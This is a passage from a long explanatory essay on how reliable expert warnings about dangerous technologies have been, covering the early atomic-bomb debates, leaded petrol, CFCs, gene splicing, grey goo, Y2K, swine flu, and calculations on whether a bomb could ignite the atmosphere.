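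Joliot refused. His group had already reported in *Nature* on 18 March that fission released neutrons, and they wanted to keep publishing. Weart describes their reasons in *Scientists with a secret*. Joliot believed in openness between scientists, and he expected private copies to leak. The group pictured a bomb as tons of ordinary uranium and thought it was many years away, if anyone could make one at all. They also needed to publish first to get money to develop nuclear power. And as far as they knew, the proposal came from "two Central European refugees on the outskirts of the Columbia scientific community". Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if it had come from Fermi or Bohr. Fermi had written to Joliot two days after Szilard's first letter, but hadn't mentioned secrecy.

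George Pegram, who ran the physics department at Columbia, then decided to publish everything, partly because of a misunderstanding. Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, already knew the results, and concluded that they were no longer secret. But Goldhaber knew because Szilard had told him in confidence.

On 22 April Joliot's group published their estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. Two days later, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive, and by the end of the month officials in Berlin had decided to collect all the uranium in Germany. Scientists in Britain and the Soviet Union also reacted to the paper. Szilard had been right that a publication could start a race, though German physicists might well have soon made the same measurement.

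### "It would take the entire efforts of a country"

By April 1939 most of the leading physicists accepted that a chain reaction might be possible, and the argument moved on to whether anyone could build a bomb. Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element with slightly different masses. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235. Bohr had worked out in February that slow neutrons were splitting the uranium-235. Isotopes are extremely difficult to separate because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Producing one kilogram of uranium-235 would take at least 140 kilograms of natural uranium.

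On 16 April Bohr discussed the question with Wigner and others at Princeton and decided that the answer was no. He said, "It would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb." He didn't think one was physically impossible. At a meeting of the American Physical Society two weeks later, he insisted that a chain reaction in pure uranium-235 could in theory destroy everything for miles around a laboratory.

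Bohr was roughly right about how much effort a bomb would take. The United States eventually spent about $2 billion and separated uranium on an industrial scale at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. But he was wrong to conclude that nobody would make that effort. His knowledge of nuclei gave him no special authority on whether a government at war would spend that much on one weapon. A lay person could have accepted all of his physics and still had a reasonable scope doubt about his conclusion.

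Rudolf Peierls, a physicist at Birmingham, had similar doubts. In June he wrote a paper on how to calculate a critical mass but hesitated to publish it, because he didn't want to draw attention to the subject. He went ahead once he was convinced that ordinary uranium had a negligible chance of sustaining a chain reaction and that nobody was likely to separate enough uranium-235. When war came in September, Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, thought that a bomb couldn't be made. Frederick Lindemann, who advised Winston Churchill and usually disagreed with Tizard, thought the same. Both were wrong, although agreement between rivals is often a good sign that experts have reached their views independently.

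Even the people warning about a bomb thought it would be unwieldy. Szilard wrote at the end of March that it would probably be too heavy for an aeroplane, though a boat could carry it.

None of this was secret. Newspapers began reporting fission on 28 January, and on 11 February the magazine *Science News Letter* mentioned explosives in its coverage, though only to play down the idea that experiments would blow the world to bits. In May William Laurence wrote in the *New York Times* that a tiny amount of uranium-235 could blow a hole 100 miles across. As war approached, the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow wrote in the magazine *Discovery* that if a bomb was possible, some laboratory would certainly make it. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939, scientist or not, could have known that such weapons were conceivable.

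A lay person could learn little more than that from the newspapers, because the numbers in them were useless. The hole Laurence described was far bigger than anything physicists had suggested at their meeting a week earlier. Someone who read him and then heard that Bohr thought a bomb impractical might reasonably have dismissed the subject as journalistic exaggeration.

### The Einstein letter and 6,000 dollars

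In July 1939 Szilard and Wigner began to worry that Germany would buy uranium from the Belgian Congo. Szilard knew that Einstein was a friend of the Belgian queen, so they drove to Long Island to ask for his help. Einstein had not heard of a chain reaction before, but he quickly saw what it implied. After consulting others, Szilard drafted a letter to Roosevelt, and Einstein signed a version dated 2 August. They warned that a single bomb, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. They asked only for someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists and perhaps help the physicists find private money.

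Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew the president, didn't deliver the letter until 11 October. Roosevelt then set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard recalled telling the committee on 21 October that he needed about $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 with the experiments that would follow. The army's representative objected that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Wigner replied politely that if weapons mattered so little, perhaps the army could manage with a smaller budget. The officer then promised them the money.

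The $6,000 arrived in early 1940. The project that built the bomb cost more than 300,000 times as much. Szilard wrote that until the money came, nobody in the United States was testing whether natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction. In June 1940 Briggs dissolved a technical committee that included Szilard, Fermi and Wigner, because he feared that if the research came to nothing, Congress would ask why the government had spent large sums on the advice of foreigners and recent immigrants. This delayed the work by another six months.

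The government responded only slightly to the warning with Einstein's name on it, treating the bomb as a remote possibility worth a few experiments. That was a fairly accurate reading of expert opinion, given what Fermi and Bohr thought in 1939.

### A few kilograms

By the spring of 1940 Frisch had moved to Birmingham and was working with Peierls. They asked how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need, rather than whether ordinary uranium would explode. Badash and colleagues report that they calculated a critical mass of only a few kilograms. Most physicists had assumed tons. Their memorandum also covered how to bring the pieces together quickly, because if a stray neutron starts the reaction too early, the uranium blows itself apart before much of it has split.

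This undermined one of the main reasons for doubt. Bohr and Peierls had been right that separating uranium-235 would be very hard, but the difficulty depends on how much you need. A country that couldn't hope to separate tons might manage a few kilograms. The calculation required no new particle or experiment, so someone could have done it in 1939. Peierls had published most of the mathematics himself, but he had been sure that nobody would ever have the material.

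British research had been close to stopping, and the memorandum kept it going. A government committee code-named MAUD took up the question and concluded in 1941 that atomic bombs were beyond Britain's means but might not be very hard for the United States to build. As Wellerstein told Grace, the Americans instead thought by about 1941 that reactors were probably feasible but that bombs were probably too difficult to be worth the effort.

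The committee sent its report to the United States, where the chairman of the uranium committee didn't pass it on. A British emissary came to find out what had happened to it and spent his time persuading American scientific administrators that the report's conclusions were right. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, identifies Mark Oliphant, a Birmingham physicist, as the person who brought the argument over. On an earlier visit in 1941, Oliphant had found that Fermi was interested only in whether a reactor would work, not in bombs.

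Secrecy had also slowed the Americans down. Szilard had campaigned for it in 1939, but he later complained that Harold Urey, the chemist studying how to separate uranium-235, had orders not to discuss the work with him or Fermi. As a result, none of them could tell the government that a practicable amount of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb.

The most important convert was Vannevar Bush, who ran American defence research. He took control of the uranium work and sped it up, and in late 1942 the army began building the plants to produce a bomb. Bush expected the project to cost $400 million and to produce bombs by about the start of 1945. It cost five times that, and the first bomb was ready in July 1945.

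In Gregory Lewis's earlier example of someone asking about explosives in the early 1940s, deferring to physicists wouldn't have been enough in mid-1941, because physicists in Britain and America disagreed. His suggestion of watching who changes their mind would have worked, but only for someone with access to the secret discussions. American administrators did change their minds once they had heard the British argument.

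### What did Szilard's efforts change?

Physics World's *Leo Szilard* gives the usual account, that Einstein's letter "eventually led to the creation of the Manhattan Project". Wellerstein disagrees. He thinks some other part of the government would have set up a similar committee without the letter, and that the push for a bomb came from the British. Badash and colleagues also think a bomb project was likely without the letter, but they think it helped get the government to support physics.

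The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, commissioned Katja Grace to check whether Szilard had predicted a dangerous technology and reduced the risk from it. MIRI's *New report* summarises her conclusions and cautions that nobody vetted them separately. She found that Szilard was right about several things, including that a chain reaction was possible and could make a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any before it. His patent neither kept the idea secret nor got the military interested. He did persuade physicists to withhold many sensitive results, until Joliot's publication largely ended the effort. On balance this probably slowed the German project, but it may not have mattered, since the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. The letter led to the uranium committee, but the committee doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration.

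Szilard was right about the most important thing but had surprisingly little influence, partly because of his low standing. In 1934 he was a newcomer to nuclear physics, and some British physicists suspected that he wanted his patents for the money. In 1939 he was a guest at Columbia with no job. Fermi and Bohr had far better records, and a lay person comparing credentials would have chosen them over him. But many of the people who rejected Szilard's ideas had also found real faults in them.

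Szilard spent most of the 1930s asking people to trust that some element, not yet identified, could sustain a chain reaction. Frisch and Peierls were much more persuasive with a single calculation of how much uranium a bomb needed, which other physicists could check.

The table shows what a lay person who deferred to the leading authorities would have concluded at four points. This assumes the lay person could find out what those authorities thought, which was not always true. Fermi gave his 10% estimate in a private conversation, and by mid-1941 both governments were keeping their conclusions secret.

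| Date | What the leading authorities thought | What a lay person who deferred would have concluded | Evidence that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1933 | Rutherford: nobody can get useful energy from atoms by present methods | Atomic power and atomic bombs are fantasy | The discovery of fission in December 1938 |
| Late January 1939 | Fission is real and releases a lot of energy, but a chain reaction is a remote possibility (Fermi's 10%) | A great discovery, probably with no military use | The experiments of March 1939, which found that fission releases neutrons, and the estimates of two or more per fission |
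| April 1939 | Bohr: pure uranium-235 could explode, but separating enough of it would take a whole country's efforts | A bomb is possible in theory but not a practical danger | Frisch and Peierls's calculation in spring 1940 that a few kilograms would be enough |
| Mid-1941 | American committee: a bomb is probably too difficult to be worth the effort. British committee: the United States could build one | No bomb in this war, for someone who trusted the Americans; a real prospect of one, for someone who trusted the British | The British argument, once it reached Bush and his colleagues later in 1941 |

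## How often have expert warnings about a technology proved right?

The physicists who warned about an atomic bomb were right, but one case can't show how often such warnings come true. In the twentieth century specialists also warned publicly about leaded petrol, the gases in spray cans, gene splicing, self-replicating machines and two-digit dates. The record of these warnings is mixed, and some are still hard to judge.

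### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley of General Motors found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. The best-known critics of the additive were Alice Hamilton of Harvard, an authority on lead poisoning, and Yandell Henderson of Yale. The National Library of Medicine's *Yandell Henderson, 1935* describes Henderson as a leading expert on poison gases and car exhaust.

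Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and in 1924 refinery workers exposed to the lead additive in petrol went violently insane and died. Henderson estimated that 30 tons of lead a year would fall on New York's Fifth Avenue, according to Environmental Health News. But the workers had breathed the concentrated chemical, while petrol contained only about one part in a thousand. Nobody had measured how breathing exhaust for decades would affect people in the street.

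Kettering and Midgley defended their product, and Midgley falsely claimed that nothing else would raise the power of fuel. *Ethyl lead gas history* recounts that the industry later financed scientists who were willing to support it, and that those scientists set the standards for judging lead's effects on health.

The US Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925 and then appointed a committee of seven to study it. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) reported the committee's findings about seven months later in *Report of Committee of Seven Recognized Authorities*. The committee had examined about 250 drivers and garage workers and found no good grounds for a ban, but it cautioned that wider use over many years might cause chronic illness and asked for more research. The government left most of that research to the industry.

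Henderson and Hamilton were right. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in July 2021. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) estimates that ending its use will prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans and refrigerators because these gases hardly react with anything. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that the gases were so unreactive that they would survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light would break them up there and release chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it on and then reacts with another ozone molecule, so one atom can destroy many thousands of them. With less ozone, more ultraviolet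 light would reach the ground and cause skin cancer.

Other chemists had found CFCs in the air worldwide and measured the reactions in laboratories, but nobody had observed any ozone loss. Manufacturers called the theory speculative. Scientists who accepted it disagreed about the size of the effect. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 7%. Its estimate rose to about 16% in 1979 and fell to 2 to 4% in 1984.

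The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, a drop that no model had predicted. Governments agreed in Montreal in 1987 to halve production of the main CFCs, and later agreed to end it. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. Molina and Rowland were right about the danger, although the worst damage came through reactions on ice clouds they hadn't thought of.

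### Gene splicing

The warning about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, came from researchers in the field. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. They worried that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses, or genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, might escape and infect people. They had no record of such harm, but they argued that the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, has relatives that live in the human gut, and that nobody knew what the altered bacteria would do.

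Some biologists thought the risk was imaginary. James Watson, who had signed the letter, soon argued that the pause should end. Others wanted much stricter limits. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. The US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into detailed rules in 1976.

Researchers then tested the fear directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The institutes relaxed the rules from 1979, and no known epidemic has come from such an experiment. Calling the letter a false alarm would be a little unfair, since it said only that there might be a danger and asked people to find out.

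### Self-replicating nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler predicted machines the size of molecules that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If one escaped and could feed on ordinary matter, its descendants might consume all life on Earth, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". As evidence, he pointed out that living cells already copy themselves, and he calculated that a machine that copied itself every 1,000 seconds would have more than 68 billion descendants after ten hours. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes a machine that nobody knew how to build and an unlimited supply of food and energy.

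Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that the machines were impossible because no mechanical fingers could be small enough, or release atoms cleanly enough, to do the work. Drexler replied that his designs didn't need such fingers. Governments funded nanotechnology and did almost nothing about grey goo. In 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone would build such machines in the foreseeable future.

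That year Drexler revised his own warning. In a paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that factories using molecular machines wouldn't need anything that could copy itself and roam free, so grey goo could hardly arise unless someone built it on purpose. He thought other weapons made with the technology were a more pressing concern. Nobody has built such a self-copying machine, so the original claim remains untested.

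### The year-2000 fault

To save memory, programmers often stored years as two digits, so some computers would read "00" as 1900 instead of 2000. A few programmers pointed this out in the 1970s, and Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, brought it to wide attention with a magazine article in 1993. The evidence for the fault was excellent because anyone could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward.

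Almost everyone accepted that the Y2K bug existed, but people disagreed about how much it would matter. Edward Yardeni, a well-known Wall Street economist, gave a 70% chance of a global recession, while others thought consultants were exaggerating to sell repairs. Governments and companies spent roughly $300 billion or more on checking and rewriting software. On 1 January 2000 there were scattered failures, some serious for the people affected. For example, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. There was no recession, and power stations kept running.

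### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Two of these five warnings were clearly right about a widespread danger, but five hand-picked cases can't provide a base rate. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* collected more cases, but it wasn't designed to measure accuracy. The first volume, from 2001, covers 14 hazards, including asbestos, radiation and CFCs. All 14 are what the Agency calls false negatives, where authorities had an early warning and didn't act on it. The editors asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake and received none they considered suitable.

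Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) tried to fill the gap in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, a study that two of them retell in the Agency's second volume. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which someone had accused regulators of acting on a danger that wasn't real. Most of their 88 cases came from a few books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk wasn't there.

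In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner class only four of 88 cases as false alarms: the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, the warning labels on saccharin, the long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a blight returned. They class 28 of the others as real risks and 32 as undecided. In another 11 cases, no regulator had acted. The remaining 13 involved either another risk that the critics had left out or a trade-off between two risks.

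Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their figures cast doubt on the critics' lists, since people looking for unnecessary regulation would presumably have chosen their best examples. But the study doesn't show that 95% of warnings are right. It leaves out forgotten alarms, as well as warnings so clearly correct that no critic disputed them. It also examines regulation rather than warnings, so it doesn't count the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, a harmful false alarm that health agencies rejected.

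The result also depends on what counts as a real risk. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that Hansen and colleagues called some risks real when nobody had shown any actual or potential harm, for example by treating a disputed statistical association as cause and effect. Of the 32 cases the study called clearly real or clearly false, it called 4 false, or 12.5%. Counting all 11 unregulated alarms as false too would raise the figure to 15 out of 43, or 35%. That is probably too high, since one of the 11 is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

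### Why is there no clean base rate?

With a complete list of expert warnings about technologies, a listener could use the share that proved right as a rough estimate of how likely the next warning is to be right, without applying Bayes' rule. Nobody has such a list, and the partial lists give very different shares.

| Collection | How the cases came to be in it | Judged to be false alarms |
|---|---|---|
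| European Environment Agency, first volume | Authorities had neglected an early warning | 0 of 14 |
| Hansen and Tickner | Critics had called the regulation unnecessary | 4 of 88 |
| Mazur | The warning had caused a public controversy between 1948 and 1971 | 13 of 31 |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The warning was of serious environmental harm that would be costly to avert | 26 of 26 |

The third row comes from a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur, which Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews. The last row comes from *Research to date on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011), testimony to a US congressional subcommittee by three opponents of climate regulation. They describe their findings as preliminary, but their scoring is hard to defend because the 26 alarms they scored as incorrect include asbestos and lung disease, leaded petrol,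 and CFCs and the ozone layer.

Even with fair scoring, people could get almost any answer depending on how they find cases. Suppose experts give 100 warnings, and 20 of them concern real dangers. Authorities heed 10 of those 20 and prevent the harm, but ignore the other 10, and disasters follow. A historian who starts from the disasters and looks for earlier warnings will find 10, all of them right. A critic who collects warnings after which nothing happened will find 90, including the 10 that authorities heeded, and may conclude that experts are always wrong. Both could be honest and still miss the true figure, which is 20%.

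When people act on a warning, it can be very hard to tell whether it was right. Italy and Russia did much less about the year-2000 computer bug than the United States and Britain, yet they also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the money spent on it was wasted. But Italy and Russia could use software that foreign suppliers had already corrected, and they had started late enough to learn which problems mattered. The warning about ozone is easier to judge because scientists measured the damage and its cause before the treaty restricting CFCs had much effect. Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA later simulated a world in which CFC use kept growing every year, and found that about two thirds of its ozone would be gone by 2065.

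The share of warnings that proved right also depends on the reference class, the group of cases that the new warning supposedly belongs to. Of the five warnings above, three identified a real fault or hazard, and two of those three identified one that was certain to do harm around the world if nobody acted. Only Drexler's was about the end of all life, and it hasn't come true. Someone worried about a new technology could therefore defend a starting estimate of 60%, 40% or zero.

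### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

Perhaps a listener can do without a base rate by looking for signs that a particular warning is credible. Richard Clarke, a White House counter-terrorism adviser who had warned about al-Qaeda before September 2001, and R. P. Eddy, another former security official, propose some in *Warnings*. They call an expert whose correct warning goes unheeded a Cassandra, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed. They studied disasters that Cassandras had foreseen, including Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima meltdowns and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and looked for what the cases had in common.

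The result is the "Cassandra Coefficient", a set of 24 factors about the warning, the officials who could act on it, the person giving it and the critics. Garber (2017) explains in *Warnings*, a review of the book, that an analyst has to judge each factor subjectively, so the coefficient isn't a formula. Some of the factors are that the disaster has never happened before, that nobody is clearly responsible for preventing it, that officials can't follow the technical evidence, and that the person warning them is unpleasant to deal with.

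Most of these factors help explain why officials would ignore a warning, but a false warning could have all of them. Grey goo, for example, had never happened before and was nobody's responsibility. MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* reports three signs from a talk by Clarke that are more relevant to whether a warning is true: the person giving it should be a recognised expert in the field, rely on data, and invite other experts to prove them wrong. On a generous reading, the five warnings score as follows.

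| Warning | Recognised expert in the field? | Data? | Invited tests? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Yes | On poisoned workers, but not on the public | Yes | Right |
| CFCs | Good chemists, but new to the study of the atmosphere | On the gases and reactions, but not on lost ozone | Yes | Right |
| Gene splicing | Yes | None showing harm | Yes | No harm found |
| Nanomachines | There was hardly a field yet | None | Yes | Untested |
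| Year 2000 | Yes | Tests of real software | Yes | Fault real, no collapse |

Willingness to be tested doesn't help separate the right warnings from the wrong ones here, because all these scientists had it. Judging by expertise would have favoured Berg's warning over Molina and Rowland's. Data is the best guide of the three, but it failed in the swine flu alarm of 1976. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died, with a virus resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. As far as anyone knew, a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. The leading flu experts unanimously advised President Ford to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but by then about 40 million people had received the vaccine, which was linked to a rare and sometimes fatal nerve disease.

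Those experts had excellent credentials and real data, but they were less good at listening to objections. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but the committee never properly discussed this. British researchers had also given the virus to six volunteers, and only four became even slightly ill. Clarke's third sign might therefore have made a careful listener hesitate, but people outside the closed meeting would have struggled to see it.

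The coefficient can also miss true warnings. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) applied it to Madoff, whom several financial experts had suspected of fraud for years. The person giving the warning scored high, but the warning and the critics scored low, and the reviewer concluded the method would have given the case fairly low priority. The reviewer, a professional investor, adds that thousands of equally competent people warn about particular companies, and that the correct warnings look much like the mistaken ones.

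Clarke and Eddy know that most predictions of doom are wrong, but they drew their factors only from past warnings that came true. They found that nearly all Cassandras rely on data. To know whether this makes a warning more likely to be right, one would also have to find out how many of the people whose warnings proved wrong relied on data. A reader commenting on *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke's own summary of the argument in The Pennsylvania Gazette, made a similar point, that someone who started a blog predicting a slump for every large city in the world would be right about a few of them without having any special insight.

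### What separated the good warnings from the bad?

Mazur's book is a better guide because it compares true alarms with false ones. He found that warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were right more often than those from government agents or campaign groups. Warnings that appeared on their own were also right more often than those that appeared amid other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. Molina and Rowland's warning closely matches this profile of a true alarm, but Berg's roughly matches it too.

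In the five cases, the most useful feature of a warning seems to be a measurement of at least one step towards harm. Lead had already poisoned people, CFCs were in the air and the faulty dates were in the software. Berg and Drexler worried about things nobody had made yet. However, a measurement supports only the step it measures. Testing a payroll program could show that it would fail, but not that a recession would follow. The virus at Fort Dix was real, but the experts were wrong about whether it would spread. A warning without a measurement can still be right, since Leo Szilard had none to support his until 1939.

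It is easy to read too much into five cases. If three of the warnings identified something real and two didn't, an irrelevant feature shared by exactly three of the five has a 1 in 10 chance of matching the right three, because there are ten ways to choose three warnings from five. Anyone who tried 24 such features, all unrelated to each other, would have a 92% chance of finding at least one perfect match by luck. Three successes in a random sample of five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and these five aren't a random sample, because they are all warnings that people still remember.

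## How have scientists checked fears that an experiment could destroy the world?

Leaded petrol and CFCs did their harm over decades, so scientists could measure some of the damage and governments could change course. A few warnings have been about a single experiment starting a reaction that might consume the whole planet, and nobody can test such a fear by running the experiment. In the best-known cases physicists did a calculation and dismissed the danger, and everyone else had to decide whether to trust them.

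### Jokes and early reassurances

In 1903 Rutherford playfully suggested to a colleague, who published the remark, that the right detonator might send a wave of atomic disintegration through all matter and turn the globe into helium. Badash and colleagues say that people came to associate Rutherford with the idea that "some fool in a laboratory" might blow up the universe. Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford in Montreal, called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator to go off. But he also pointed out that when one radioactive atom breaks up, it doesn't set off the next.

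By 1922 physicists had a more definite mechanism to worry about. Francis Aston's measurements of atomic masses showed that four hydrogen atoms weigh slightly more than one helium atom, so turning hydrogen into helium should release energy. He told the British Association that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. He also said that the process might get out of control and detonate all the water on earth, but that the probability was "too remote to be considered seriously". He offered no calculation, so his audience could judge this claim only by his reputation.

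Robert Millikan, the head of Caltech, did give a reason. He argued that only the heavy radioactive elements release energy when they disintegrate, and that they make up less than 1% of matter. He ignored hydrogen fusion, which Aston had described publicly several years earlier.

Rutherford had a better argument when he told a friend not to worry about atomic disintegration, because if it were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". This appeals to a natural test, in which the conditions of an experiment have already occurred in nature and we can see the result. It works only if the conditions were the same, which is why Otto Frisch's argument from intact uranium deposits failed. Likewise, the earth's long survival couldn't show what would happen to air heated by an atomic bomb.

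### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Edward Teller asked in 1942 whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023). He studied the question with Emil Konopinski during the war. The calculation people usually cite is in a secret Los Alamos report that the two wrote with Cloyd Marvin. It is dated August 1946, 13 months after the first bomb test, Trinity, and it isn't clear whether the physicists had relied on exactly the same argument at the time of the test.

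Fire spreads only if it produces heat faster than it loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked whether a nuclear reaction in very hot air could do the same:

1. They looked for the most dangerous reaction and chose the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and the other common nuclei in it are more stable.
2. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed that any two that touched would react and release 17.7 million electron volts (MeV). Wherever they were unsure, their policy was to exaggerate the danger.
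3. They worked out how fast the air would lose energy. Hot nuclei pass energy to electrons, which radiate it as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating the surroundings.
4. They compared the two rates at each temperature. The air could ignite only at a temperature where production caught up with losses, and they found no such temperature.

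Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that radiation losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions". The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, to only about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees.

That is a thin margin, but they thought no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. To heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to split about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air, and they expected at most 1% to go there. The Hiroshima bomb split less than a kilogram. A hydrogen bomb worried them more because it would lose less of its energy as radiation. But in a larger ball of hot air, the escaping light would collide with electrons and carry off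 extra energy, which should stop the reaction within a few hundred metres.

They sound more confident in their summary than on their last page. The summary calls a chain reaction in air impossible, even with much larger bombs. At the end they write only that it is unreasonable to expect one, and they leave open a distant possibility that some less simple kind of burning could sustain itself. They add that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere disastrously. Because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, they thought further work was "highly desirable". Their candour is reassuring, but it is worrying that their colleagues were planning bombs a thousand times more powerful.

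The public got a shorter answer when Time reported that Hans Bethe, who had spent three years working on the bomb, had told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely". Percy Bridgman, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures, wasn't satisfied. In March 1946, before a planned underwater test, he wrote to Bethe that an explosion might ignite the water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider.

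In a calculation published in 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Livermore weapons laboratory worked out what it would take for a nuclear bomb to ignite the oceans. The water would need about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as it has, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever tested.

### Where does "three in a million" come from?

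Many people have heard that the Manhattan Project's physicists calculated a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and went ahead anyway. The story comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's scientific leaders.

Later accounts of the article differ. According to Nautilus, Compton decided that the project should go ahead only if the chance of catastrophe was below three in a million. But Horgan writes in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. Horgan's figure is nine times smaller, and it is a calculated result rather than a limit.

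The physicist H. C. Dudley revived the story in 1975. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and, according to Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, that there was "no chance whatever" of such a disaster. The 1946 report gives no probability. Its safety factor is a ratio of energies, which nobody can convert into odds without judging how likely the calculation is to be wrong. The three-in-a-million figure is best treated as hearsay, but "no chance whatever" is too strong, because a proof that something is impossible can contain a mistake.

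### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

The catastrophe can happen whether the argument is sound or flawed. A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound.

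Suppose that a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Then:

$$P(X) = (10^{-9} \times 0.999) + (10^{-3} \times 10^{-3}) \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}$$

The overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the original calculation would hardly help:

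| Calculated risk | Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| Zero | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion, with a second, independent argument | 1 in a million that both are flawed | 1 in 1,000 | About 2 in a billion |

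The chance of a flaw is hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model, based mostly on biomedical papers, which suggests that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. A paper can also be wrong without being bad enough to retract. Longer arguments have more places to go wrong. One analysis of an American particle collider used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk of disaster was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

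The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1 March 1954 shows how careful physicists can go wrong. The designers expected between 4 and 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers understood nuclear physics well enough, but their model left out the large share of the energy that came from lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel.

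Bravo released roughly two to four times the predicted energy. An error that large would have exceeded the 1.6 safety factor in the 1946 report. But Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts. This made their margin of 1.6 much safer than the same margin on a best guess.

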